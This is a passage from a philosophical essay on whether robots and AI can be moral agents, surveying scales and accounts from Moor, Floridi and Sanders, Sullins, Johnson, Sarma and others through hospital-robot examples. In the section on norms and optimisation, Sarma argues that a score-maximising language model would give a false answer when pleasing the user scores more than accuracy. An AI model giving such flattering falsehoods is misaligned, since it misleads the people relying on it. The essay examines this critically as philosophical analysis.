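Now suppose a robot takes one end of the piano. The man still aims to get the piano onto the truck, but the robot has only a programmed function. Miller calls the robot's part a "doing" instead of an action. The man and the robot can adjust to each other's movements, and the piano's arrival on the truck both achieves the man's aim and fulfils the robot's function. Miller thinks this only resembles joint action, because existing robots have no beliefs or intentions.

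Miller also thinks that supervising a robot differs from supervising a person. A ward manager has authority over a hospital porter. If she tells him to deliver the insulin first, he can recognise her right to give the order, object to it, or be required to explain why he ignored it. She has only causal control over a robot, much as she has over a lift. Miller therefore allows that a robot could fill a simple organisational role, such as moving furniture around a warehouse, but denies that it could fill an institutional role, such as nurse or police officer, because rights and duties partly define those jobs.

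Nyholm is more willing than Miller to call what the robot does agency. In practice they agree on a good deal, since both have people choose the goals.

### The parts of a delivery system

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel divides a traditional socio-technical system into technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, by which he means the rules that people follow. He adds two parts for systems that use AI. Artificial agents act without constant direction and adapt to their surroundings, and technical norms are rules in computer code that govern how those agents behave.

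In a hospital that uses a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, the parts might be as follows.

| Part | In the hospital | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | The robot's wheels and locked drawer, the lifts and the automatic doors | How much the robot carries, how fast, and where it can go |
| Human agents | Pharmacists, nurses, technicians, and patients in the corridor | What the robot carries and when; people can also misuse it, rescue it or campaign for different rules |
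| Institutions | The policy on urgent medicines, the duty to sign for morphine, and the contract with the manufacturer | Who may use the robot, whose needs come first, and who has to fix it |
| Artificial agent | The software that plans routes and schedules trips | The route and timing of each trip, and its own later choices if it learns |
| Technical norms | Code that puts orders marked "urgent" first and stops the robot when somebody is close | Which routes and schedules the software may choose |

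People, machines and institutions can interact in ways nobody planned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot makes six trips an hour and receives twelve orders, four of them urgent. It delivers all four urgent orders within the hour, along with two routine ones. Then the nurses discover that routine orders arrive sooner if marked "urgent", and soon they mark every order that way. The robot now delivers orders in the sequence it received them. If the truly urgent ones are spread evenly through the queue, only two of the four arrive within the hour.

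The nurses have changed their habits, each for a sensible reason, while the hospital's policy and the robot's code have stayed the same. The hospital could respond by changing almost any part of the system. It could buy a second robot, discipline nurses who mislabel orders, or change the code so that the name of the drug decides what is urgent. It could also have the software learn which orders are urgent, but in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel warns that systems that learn are harder to control than traditional ones and more likely to have unintended effects.

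### Institutions and the rules built into robots

For van de Poel, institutions include more than written policy. He uses a classification by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, based on whom a rule applies to, what it permits, requires or forbids, when it applies, and what happens to someone who breaks it. The nurses' labelling trick is only a shared strategy, which each nurse follows because it benefits her, so a hospital that reviewed only its written rules would have missed the problem. Stepping aside for the robot may be a norm, which people expect of one another but do not enforce with penalties. The duty to sign for morphine is a full rule, because a nurse who ignores it can lose her job.

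Philosophers disagree about whether an institution itself acts. Latour's remark about the Air Force suggests that it does. Miller thinks that only its members act, and that large organisations consist of layers of joint actions. In the hospital, the pharmacists prepare the medicines, the transport staff move them with the robot's help, and the nurses give them to patients. These three joint actions make up the larger joint action of treating the patients, and there is no need to suppose that the hospital has a mind of its own. Brey treats an organisation both as a network of people and things and as a single component of larger networks.

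Institutions outlast the people in them. Miller notes that new people can take over the same roles, as each generation of police officers replaces the last. A rule written by a hospital manager can therefore still govern the hospital, or its robot, long after the manager has retired.

According to Asaro, a policy built into a robot can shield people from blame much as an office rule does. But a nurse bound by such a rule usually has some choice. If a patient's heart stops and the rules require a signature before anyone opens the medicine drawer, she can open it first and explain later.

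A robot can remove a nurse's choice to break a rule. If its code keeps a drawer locked until she presents her badge, and she has left the badge in her coat, she cannot open the drawer even when she has good reason to. Van de Poel's distinction between institutions and technical norms explains how this differs from an office rule. An institution works because people expect each other to follow it, so they can still break it and face the consequences, whereas code works through physical causes and can be designed to allow no exceptions. The nurse at the locked drawer therefore has a better excuse than one who followed an office rule, and anyone who wants to question the decision has to look to the hospital and the manufacturer.

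Asaro also gives a military example, in which commanders are responsible for issuing orders and soldiers for carrying them out. He says that in war crimes cases courts usually hold the commanders to account, not the soldiers who were "following orders". This understates soldiers' responsibility, because the Nuremberg tribunal after the Second World War expected a soldier to recognise some orders as criminal and did not accept superior orders as a complete defence. Nobody checks a robot's built-in rules in this way unless designers keep a person in a position to refuse to carry them out.

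### What each account gives the artefact

| Account | Causal influence | Share in intention | Agency of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latour | Yes | Yes; person and thing form a new goal together | No; action belongs to people and things in association |
| Verbeek | Yes | Yes; intention is spread over person and thing | No; it acts as a mediator for people |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | Yes | No, though it can influence what people intend | Causal agency only |
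| Brey | Yes | No; it has only the purposes that people gave it | Not for ordinary artefacts |
| Nyholm | Yes | It pursues goals that people set | Yes, but limited and under supervision |
| Miller | Yes | No; it has a function instead of an aim | No; it performs "doings" |
| Van de Poel | Yes | No | It can operate on its own, but not as a moral agent |

These writers all agree that artefacts have causal influence, which is enough to justify studying the whole system when a robot does harm. They disagree most about intention. Latour and Verbeek see that things change what people want and conclude that people and things share intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that the Volkswagen software helped to shape the engineers' intentions, but attribute those intentions only to the engineers. Their account seems better because it includes the software's influence without attributing intentions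 to the software.

On most of these accounts, a more capable delivery robot would have more influence but no more moral agency. Brey comes closest to Asaro's scale. He suggests that a robot able to deliberate about right and wrong, but not to bear responsibility, could be a "quasi-moral agent". He presents the term as new, but Asaro had used it in 2006 when he compared robots with children.

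## Other scales of machine moral agency

Asaro's five positions are one of several attempts to rank machines by their moral abilities. The best-known alternative appeared in 2006, the same year as his paper. Others use more than one dimension, and engineers have scales that measure only how much a machine does without human help. The same robot can rank high on one scale and low on another.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

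In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) restates the scale he published the year before. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anybody intended them. A computerised watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys also count, because they reduce the need for slave boys to ride in races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. Examples include aircraft devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close, and cash machines, which check the customer's balance and often limit daily withdrawals.

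An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. In 2007, Moor thought such robots were still futuristic, and his examples are fictional, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting. A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements about a wide range of situations and often justify them. It also has intentionality, consciousness and free will. Moor's main example is a normal adult human.

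Machines can also be unethical agents. A personal computer that a virus has taken over to send spam is an implicit unethical agent in Moor's terms. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, adds the example of a slot machine whose design gets people to spend as much time and money on it as possible. Moor also describes a machine that goes from being an ethical impact agent to an unethical one at the turn of the century, although nobody has altered it. It stores years as two digits, so it treats 2000 as earlier than 1999.

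Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thinks full agency is too ambitious for now and implicit agency too modest. He argues that an explicit agent would need the right information and an acceptable way of processing it, but not consciousness or free will, just as a chess program can play chess without them. He would test such a robot one area at a time, by comparing its decisions with human judgements and asking it to justify its decisions. A robot might, for example, be competent to distribute aid after a hurricane but incompetent at most other things. Whether people should use a competent robot is a separate question, since they may reasonably want to make some choices themselves, such as what to have for dinner.

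It can be hard to tell an implicit agent from an explicit one. Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take her medicine and she refuses. The robot scores the likely harm of a missed dose from 0 to 10 and assigns a fixed weight of 4 to her right to refuse. If the harm scores above 4, it calls a nurse. A missed vitamin pill scores 1, so the robot does not call, but a missed dose of heart medicine scores 7, so it does. The robot seems explicit because it resolves a conflict between two moral considerations. But it makes only one kind of comparison, in one kind of situation, using a weight its designers chose, so it also resembles an implicit agent such as a cash machine with a withdrawal limit.

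Moor accepts that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. He also says that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them, so a robot that behaved as though it had principles might qualify. The summary in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his version of the scale for the magazine Philosophy Now, leaves out that qualification. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, a roboticist asks which kind of agent his own robot is. The article describes implicit agents as those designed to avoid bad effects and explicit agents as those that can reason about ethics. A robot that predicts the results of its actions and rejects the harmful ones seems to fit both descriptions.

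The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) argues that Moor's four categories do not separate machines by how they work, and that he never defines a moral agent. The second objection is more serious, because without a definition it is unclear whether a watch has a little moral agency or none. Misselhorn doubts that impact agents and implicit agents are agents at all, because the good or bad in them comes entirely from their users and designers. If she is right, the lower half of the scale ranks machines by their moral importance, and only the upper half ranks them by moral agency.

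### Two axes instead of one

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen replace the single scale with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. They divide the resulting space into three regions. Operational morality covers simple devices, whose designers and users determine everything morally important about them. Functional morality covers machines that can, to some extent, assess and respond to moral challenges themselves. Full moral agency requires a great deal of both autonomy and sensitivity.

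Misselhorn illustrates the axes with four artefacts. A hammer has neither autonomy nor ethical sensitivity, although someone can use it to crack a skull. A child safety lock has no autonomy but has a little ethical sensitivity, which its designers built in. An aircraft's autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little or no sensitivity. MedEthEx, a computer program for learning medical ethics, has a lot of sensitivity and little or no autonomy, because it only advises.

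A scheme with two axes may not determine which of two machines is closer to full moral agency. The autopilot has more autonomy than MedEthEx but less ethical sensitivity, and the scheme doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Ranking machines on a single scale such as Asaro's requires either setting that trade-off or ignoring it.

Wallach and Allen put both the autopilot and MedEthEx in the region of functional morality. Misselhorn concludes that a machine can have functional morality without being an agent, since MedEthEx does nothing on its own. The autopilot is also an awkward case, because a machine with almost no ethical sensitivity should have little functional morality if that means the capacity to assess moral challenges.

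### Levels of abstraction and a moral threshold

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to take into account. At that level, they look for three properties. A system is interactive if it and its environment act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside trigger. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes each property as more demanding than the one before.

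On Floridi and Sanders's account, whether a robot vacuum is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which someone observes it. The vacuum is interactive because it turns when it hits a chair, and autonomous in a thin sense because it leaves its dock on a timer. Over a few weeks it stops getting caught under the sofa. To its owner, who sees only its movements, it has changed its rules and is therefore adaptable. An engineer who can read the code sees a fixed procedure for updating a map, with no change of rules. The vacuum is therefore an agent at the owner's level but may not be one at the engineer's. Floridi and Sanders do not think this makes agency a matter of taste, because people can state which level they are using and justify it by their purpose.

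On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. People decide which it has caused by choosing a quantity to observe and agreeing on a threshold. The agent counts as good while it stays within the threshold and as evil if it crosses it. For example, a hospital might measure how long patients lie on the floor after a fall and set the threshold at ten minutes. A care robot that always brings help within eight minutes is then morally good at that level of abstraction, and one that takes 25 minutes is evil. "Good" and "evil" are much milder terms here than they sound, because they imply nothing about motives, and both robots may feel nothing.

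Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. Their example is a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of a good action but is only playing a game and is not morally responsible for saving anyone. A robot could be accountable in the same way, and if it did harm, people could modify, disconnect or delete it. Moor similarly suggests that people could hold robots causally responsible and repair them. This is weaker than Nissenbaum's accountability, which requires someone who can answer for what happened, and deleting a program would not meet that requirement.

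Floridi and Sanders do not require a moral agent to be responsible for its actions, which makes it easy for a machine to qualify. Much of the opposition to their view comes from philosophers who think responsibility is essential to moral agency.

### Autonomy, apparent intention and a role

In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) proposes a test with three conditions instead of a scale of levels. The robot must be autonomous, appear to act with intention, and fill a role whose duties it appears to understand. Sullins counts a robot that meets all three conditions as a moral agent, even if it is not a person.

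Sullins rejects the simpler picture of a user acting on a victim through a tool. He points out that breeders and trainers shape guide dogs for human purposes, which makes the dogs a kind of technology, yet people credit both the trainer and the dog. Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, takes him to mean that the dog, and by extension a sufficiently autonomous robot, has some moral responsibility. Floridi and Sanders use a working dog to make nearly the opposite point, that a moral agent need not be responsible. Balogh replies that a dog has its own nature before anyone trains it, whereas a robot is entirely human-made.

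The condition about a role is unusual because a robot can meet it through a change in its surroundings. Suppose a hospital moves a robot from carrying laundry to watching over confused patients at night. Its hardware and software stay the same, since the software already covers both jobs, including what a night attendant is supposed to do. But the robot now has a role with duties towards patients, so it may meet a condition it previously failed. This brings Sullins closer to the system view than Moor is. It is also odd to say that the robot's own agency has increased, since the hospital only reassigned it.

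### How engineers rate autonomy

Engineers usually rate a machine by how much of a task it performs without a person. SAE International, a standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

- At Level 0, a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings.
- At Level 1, the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- At Level 2, it controls both, while the driver watches the road.
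- At Level 3, the car watches the road too, but the driver has to take over when it asks.
- At Level 4, it needs nobody to take over, but only under certain conditions, such as within the mapped part of a city.
- At Level 5, it can drive wherever a person could.

The SAE levels describe how the work of driving is divided between car and driver. The SAE standard advises against calling these vehicles "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced do not govern themselves. This supports philosophers who warn against confusing operational autonomy with moral autonomy.

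The levels for surgical robots are similar. At Level 1 the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control. At Level 2 it carries out a task that the surgeon starts, and at Level 3 it plans part of the operation for the surgeon to approve. A Level 4 robot would make medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a Level 5 robot would need no surgeon. Audrey Lee and colleagues applied these levels in a 2024 review of the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of the 49 robots they found, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

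None of the surgical levels refers to ethics. A robot that plans its own cut through a bone does work that a surgeon used to do. It may be unable to recognize that the patient has withdrawn her consent, but it would still be rated Level 3.

### Profiles, types and an index

Some recent proposals replace a single ranking with several dimensions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose work Fourie summarises, describe an AI system by a profile of its autonomy (how far it acts without human direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), goal complexity (how elaborate its goals are) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). Systems with different profiles need different kinds of oversight. For example, a factory arm that can crush a hand needs a fence even if it only repeats one movement. A household robot that takes on many tasks needs testing on many. All four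 dimensions concern what a system can do, so a robot could score high on every one and have no ethical sensitivity.

Fourie's own typology, published in August 2026, puts the question of what type of agency an entity has before the question of how much. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Three are conventional, including the individual human moral agent and the corporation as a legal agent. Three are contested, such as the moral agency of a nation. The remaining two, individual non-human legal agency and individual non-human moral agency, are controversial, and they are the only two that could apply to a single robot. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets the standard for moral agency, but wants to leave room for legal agency, because an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it is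 not a moral agent.

Fourie counts a collective as human only if it consists of human individuals, so a hospital ward made up of nurses, rules and a robot would be a non-human collective. In his typology, the moral agency of such collectives is contested, whereas that of a single robot is controversial. For the system view, this implies that the whole ward has a somewhat better claim to moral agency than the robot does, although Fourie does not draw this out. A person could accept the ward's claim and still deny that the robot has any share in the ward's agency.

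*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) keeps Moor's four categories and adds a "Responsibility Index" for regulators, based on a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability. It links complexity to the risk-management duties in the European Union's AI Act, autonomy to the duty of human oversight, and predictability to requirements that people be able to interpret and trace what a system does. A complex, autonomous and unpredictable system would get the strictest supervision.

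Czyszczoń gives the index no units and no rule for combining its three factors, and he accepts that the thresholds still need empirical work. The choice of rule can change which robot needs more supervision. Suppose a regulator scores complexity, autonomy and unpredictability from 1 to 5. One robot scores 5, 5 and 1, and another scores 3 on all three. Adding the scores gives 11 for the first robot and 9 for the second, so the first needs more supervision. Multiplying them gives 25 and 27, so the second does.

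Czyszczoń also describes moral agency as a role that emerges from relations between people and machines, but his three factors mostly describe the machine. If a hospital dismissed half its nurses, its robot's complexity and predictability would not change, though it would be harder to say who was watching the robot. His account of the earlier debate also needs care, because he describes Floridi and Sanders as criticising Moor's scale in 2004, two years before Moor published it.

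### Three machines on every scale

Three machines show how far the scales diverge: a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a flat, a driverless taxi that carries passengers in one city, and the care robot that weighs a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose. Nobody has rated all three on every scale, so most of the placements are inferences from the definitions. SAE's levels apply only to road vehicles and the surgical levels only to surgery, so the other entries in those rows are analogies.

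| Scale | Robot vacuum | Driverless taxi | Care robot with the refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor | Ethical impact agent; also implicit if it has a sensor to stop it falling downstairs onto someone | Implicit ethical agent | Between implicit and explicit |
| Wallach and Allen | Some autonomy, almost no sensitivity; operational morality | High autonomy, little sensitivity; functional morality, like the autopilot | Modest autonomy, more sensitivity; functional morality |
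| Floridi and Sanders | Agent at the owner's level of abstraction; moral agent if it can do good or harm | Moral agent at a passenger's level, less clearly at an engineer's | Interactive and autonomous, but not adaptable while its rule stays fixed |
| Sullins | Fails: no role with duties that it appears to understand | Autonomous, in a role with duties; doubtful on intention and understanding | In a role with duties; doubtful on autonomy and understanding |
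| SAE driving levels | About Level 4 by analogy | Level 4 | About Level 2 by analogy, since a nurse stays in charge |
| Surgical levels | About Level 2 by analogy | About Level 4 by analogy | About Level 2 by analogy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Fair autonomy, low efficacy, simple goal, narrow | High autonomy and efficacy, more complex goals, narrow | Modest autonomy and efficacy, simple goals, narrow |
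| Fourie | Individual and non-human; any agency is controversial | The same | The same |
| Czyszczoń | Low complexity, fair autonomy, high predictability | High complexity and autonomy, lower predictability | Modest complexity and autonomy, high predictability |

The taxi ranks first on scales that give autonomy the most weight. The care robot ranks first on Moor's scale and on Wallach and Allen's sensitivity axis because it is the only one of the three that processes a moral consideration as such. On Floridi and Sanders's test, the vacuum can rank above the care robot because it learns and the care robot does not. These rankings are consistent because the scales measure different things. They would conflict if each scale were meant to measure how much moral agency a machine has.

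Even the taxi's place on a single scale is open to some argument. Czyszczoń classes autonomous vehicles as implicit ethical agents because their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. "Hard-coded" is not quite right, since much of a modern driverless car's behaviour comes from training. The classification still seems correct, because a car can learn to slow down near children while representing them only as objects that move unpredictably.

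Misselhorn says that autonomy and ethical sensitivity are independent, and her discussion of robot vacuums helps explain why. Suppose the old model gets stuck five times a week and the new one only once. The new model has more operational autonomy because its owner rescues it less often, but both models suck up every ladybird in their path. The engineers measured and improved how long the vacuum cleans without help, and sucking up ladybirds does not reduce that time.

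Sensitivity can even reduce autonomy. Misselhorn mentions attempts to fit a prototype Roomba robot vacuum with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. If such a module stopped the vacuum and messaged its owner whenever it detected a ladybird, the vacuum would be more sensitive but less autonomous. The care robot likewise gives up some autonomy for sensitivity each time it calls a nurse.

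Autonomy and ethical sensitivity can sometimes rise together. A better camera helps a robot vacuum avoid socks and would also help it tell a ladybird from a crumb, but the vacuum will still treat the two alike unless somebody programs it to avoid ladybirds. Moor expects that people will need to build more ethical considerations into robots as the robots become more autonomous, which is a claim about what designers should do. A car that goes from Level 2 to Level 4 takes over decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist on a narrow road, whether or not anyone has made it more sensitive to what is at stake.

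## Whether moral agency comes in degrees

Asaro connects the system view to the scale in the abstract of his 2006 paper. If people consider robots as socio-technical systems, he writes, they can think of a continuum between amoral and fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually. He does not explain how the first idea supports the second. An argument connecting them might go like this:

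1. Robots, people and institutions act together as whole systems.
2. A robot's share of the sensing, choosing and evaluating in such a system can grow.
3. So the robot's own moral agency can grow.

Both premises are plausible. A delivery robot picks routes that a porter used to pick, and a pharmacy robot can take over some of the work of ranking patients. But the premises are about how people and machines divide work, while the conclusion is about what the robot is.

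### A share of the task and a share of the agency

Suppose a robot checks on 30 sleeping patients an hour and the night nurses together check on another 30. The hospital then dismisses some of the nurses, and the rest manage only ten checks an hour. The robot still makes 30, but its share of the checks has risen from half to three-quarters. If its moral agency rose with its share, the hospital would have made the robot more of a moral agent by dismissing nurses.

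A defender of the argument could reply that the kind of work matters more than the amount. Spreadsheets do nearly all the arithmetic that accountants once did by hand, and nobody thinks they share the accountants' responsibility, but evaluating seems closer to moral agency than adding does. However, "evaluating" can mean either applying a standard or deciding whether the standard is good. The care robot that weighs a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose only applies a standard, because its designers chose the weights. It could do all the scoring in the hospital without ever questioning them. A robot that could question the weights would have a better claim to moral agency, but because of that ability and not because of its share of the work.

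The argument also moves from a whole to one of its parts. A choir can sing in four-part harmony, but no member can do so alone, and singing louder does not bring a member any closer to it.

One could read the conclusion as a claim about the system, in which the ward is the moral agent and the robot is an increasingly important part of it. On that reading, the robot's place on the scale would fall whenever the hospital hired more nurses. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, denies that a person and a machine form a joint agent. A microscope contributes to a diagnosis, but the physician alone is responsible for it.

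Asaro's scale requires the stronger claim that the robot itself becomes a moral agent by degrees. Evidence for that claim would have to come from the robot's abilities. The surrounding system might help produce those abilities, as families and schools help children become responsible, but this would not show that moral agency comes in degrees.

On the most modest reading, only the robot's causal role grows, and this is all the two premises establish. Johnson and Verdicchio take this view of the imagined AI that replaces Volkswagen's engineers.

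### Intentions

Deborah Johnson accepts both premises but denies the conclusion. In *Computer systems* (2006), she even argues that separating a machine from the practices around it takes a mental act. She expects machines to do more and more without human help, but thinks this would not make them moral agents.

Johnson relies on a standard philosophical account of action with five conditions. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. It must do something with its body, its mental states must cause the movement, the movement must have an outside effect, and that effect must be on a being that can be helped or harmed. A computer that switches off a life-support machine plausibly meets the last four conditions, but Johnson thinks it fails the first because it has no intention to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman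 called Mary. Each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots, because only he formed an intention to act. Johnson attributes this to his freedom.

Johnson's main examples are a landmine and a computer program. Soldiers bury a mine, and many years later it kills a child who steps on it. Nobody is directing the mine by then, but Johnson thinks it would be a mistake to call it autonomous, because people designed it to explode under a certain weight and placed it there. The program searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns which methods work best. Eventually its designer and user may not know exactly how it does this. Johnson thinks they have taken a risk, but that the program has not become an agent, because it still learns only as its designer programmed it to.

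Johnson says that computers are closer to being moral agents than natural objects are, because people have built purposes into them. This need not be a concession to Asaro, since something can be close to being a moral agent without partly being one.

Johnson's examples count against inferring a scale of moral agency from a machine's role in a system, since doing more of the work does not give a machine intentions. They do less to show that no machine could ever have intentions. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious and that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. This is a reason for doubt, but she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, add that she seems to assume a disputed theory of free will, on which people are free only if their choices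 are not determined.

It is also unclear why having a designer should prevent a machine from being an agent. Thomas Powers, whom Behdadi and Munthe quote, points out that parents supply a child's genes and that its upbringing resembles a set of instructions. If such outside influences ruled out agency, people would not be agents either. Unlike parents, an engineer can choose traits one by one, but this difference is smaller for a robot that learns most of its behaviour.

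### Consciousness

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Himma says that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. Someone who has been drugged into an uncontrollable rage, for example, cannot choose freely. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all this requires consciousness. He also argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel states such as pride and shame.

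Carissa Véliz makes a related objection based on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain. According to Semler's summary in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), she argues that algorithms are "moral zombies" that cannot respond to reasons or govern themselves because they are not sentient.

If moral agency requires consciousness, a robot could move through most of Asaro's positions without acquiring any moral agency. A pharmacy robot may get better at selecting patients, but that does not make it feel anything. Behdadi and Munthe report Himma's view that a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like a human being. Such a machine would meet the consciousness requirement, which the pharmacy robot does not meet even in part.

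Semler denies that consciousness is necessary for moral agency. She imagines a robot with every sophisticated ability except phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. It can still use what it perceives in memory and reasoning. Semler argues that it could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. Beliefs and desires, for example, often involve no feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without feeling anything in particular.

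These examples involve people who are conscious, so they do not show that something that has never felt anything could have beliefs or desires. The leading theories of belief give Semler better support. They define belief by what it represents or by its role in reasoning and behaviour, without reference to feeling. If one of those theories is right, a robot without feelings might be able to act on moral reasons. It would still be odd to punish the robot to make it feel ashamed.

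Dropping the requirement of consciousness also does not make moral agency easy to achieve. Semler suggests that having concepts may require being able to recombine them. For example, anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Suppose a care robot classifies giving a patient a drug she has refused as wrong, but cannot apply the same idea to entering her room after she has told it to stay out. By this standard, the robot probably lacks the concept of consent.

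### Norms and optimisation

Sarma allows degrees of agency, but only above a threshold. Agents differ in how well they respond to norms, depending on their expertise and on how much else they have to think about. Sarma regards anything that cannot respond to norms at all as an instrument, not a deficient agent, however sophisticated it is.

To respond to norms in this sense, a system must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no other good, however large, can justify crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it detects that it is about to cross one, without calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. Sarma gives the example of a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from bad data, but the pilot breaks off because continuing is not permissible.

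Sarma's argument is mainly about large language models, programs that produce text and that developers train further on people's ratings of their answers. This training combines several values into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points and a false answer would gain 101 by pleasing the user, a system that maximises the score will give the false answer. A larger penalty for inaccuracy only raises the number of points a false answer must gain to be chosen. Sarma concludes that nothing whose every step serves to maximise a score can be an agent, however capable it becomes.

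It is doubtful how far this applies to robots. A delivery robot's software might discard every route that passes within half a metre of a person and then choose the fastest route left. The robot would then never take a forbidden route, however much time it would save. Sarma would reply that the engineers have imposed a rule from outside, and that no list of rules can cover every situation as a norm does. Even if that is true, it concerns the limits of rules and does not show that optimisation makes every boundary something to be traded off against other goals. The meaning of "outside" is also unclear here, since the code that discards routes is as much a part of the robot as the code that ranks them.

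Sarma also has to explain why people are not instruments, because natural selection is a kind of optimisation too. Sarma answers that selection produced brain mechanisms that now work in their own way, without calculating fitness at every step. But a trained model may be similar, because developers adjust it until it scores well, and afterwards it normally produces answers without using the scoring system. Sarma's point about combining values into one score therefore does not settle whether the model treats every value as tradeable, which depends on what the training produced.

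Sarma thinks that observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity to respond to norms, but can never conclusively establish that a system has it. Sarma says that people who give up their principles under pressure have failed to use a capacity they still possess, whereas a language model that does the same never had it. The behaviour may look identical in both cases, so the distinction has to rest on the argument about design.

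The paper is a preprint, so it did not have to pass peer review before it circulated. It leaves the details of degrees among agents to a companion paper. Sarma considers it an open question whether engineers could add a part that really governed an optimising system, so the paper does not rule out artificial agents.

Sarma's discussion of the people who check a machine's work is relevant to the system view even if the argument about optimisation fails. A pharmacist who reviews 20 of a robot's selections an hour has three minutes for each. If the hospital raises this to 200, she has 18 seconds, which is enough to see that the form is complete but not to judge whether the selection was right. Sarma thinks people who work like this stop using their judgement and may eventually lose it. The robot would then do a larger share of the work, but the system as a whole would have less moral agency.

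### Accounts with a lower threshold

Floridi and Sanders avoid these objections because their criteria do not mention mental states. They leave mental states out partly because nobody can look directly into another mind, so people have to rely on observable features when they call one another moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe describe a more cautious response by Linda Johansson, who thinks that moral agency may require mental states but that people should treat a machine as if it had them when it shows the usual signs.

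Johnson objects that levels of abstraction that leave out the people who design and use the machine are irrelevant to moral agency. Floridi and Sanders's account also supports Asaro's continuum of moral agency less than it seems to. It lowers the threshold so that more machines count as moral agents, but at a given level of abstraction a robot either meets the criteria or does not. The account therefore does not show that there are degrees of moral agency below that threshold.

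Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, treats moral agency as a matter of degree, with moral autonomy at the upper end and responsible agency requiring less. Gogoshin follows P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through practices such as resentment, praise and blame, and asks what those practices require of people. For example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays out to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment makes him less likely to do it again because it is unpleasant, not because it teaches him that breaking promises is wrong, which he already knew. Gogoshin concludes that blame mainly shapes behaviour, and that a robot that reliably followed moral rules, if engineers could build one, would be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

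But people react to reasons as well as behaviour. If the man had stayed in the bar because another customer was having a heart attack, his friend would probably stop resenting him, even though he still failed to turn up. Gogoshin can reply that the friend can only infer the man's reasons from what he says and does, but reasons can matter even if people learn about them only through behaviour. Gogoshin also recognises that humans learn from blame because it hurts. Blame would not hurt a robot without feelings, so an engineer would have to correct it in some other way.

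Gogoshin has a stronger argument about consistency. Many people behave well out of habit or fear of disapproval and seldom examine their reasons. If membership in the moral community required moral autonomy, we would have to exclude many people who already belong to it.

### Thresholds and range properties

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes range properties, which can help to reconcile thresholds with degrees. Being inside a circle is a range property because some points inside are closer to the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside. Rawls uses the idea to explain why people are entitled to equal justice even though some have a more developed sense of justice than others. They need only a certain minimum capacity for a sense of justice.

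Moral agency might be a range property too. Himma's wording suggests something like this, since he requires only a "minimally adequate" understanding of moral concepts. Sarma's view has the same structure, with a sharp line and variation above it.

Asaro's quasi-moral agents would need two thresholds, one for partial responsibility and a higher one for full responsibility. Suppose psychologists had a test, which does not currently exist, that scored a being's ability to respond to moral reasons from 0 to 100, and people agreed to set the thresholds at 40 and 70. A child who scored 50 would be partly responsible, and two adults who scored 75 and 95 would both be fully responsible. A robot that improved from 5 to 30 would still have no responsibility because it would remain below the first threshold.

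Moral agency can have a sharp threshold, and even an intermediate category, when the ability underlying it comes in degrees. This does not establish where the lines should be or whether any robot has reached the first one. It also applies only if the underlying ability does come in degrees, and consciousness may not. If moral agency depends on several abilities, a robot could be close to the line in one and far from it in another.

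### Robots and children

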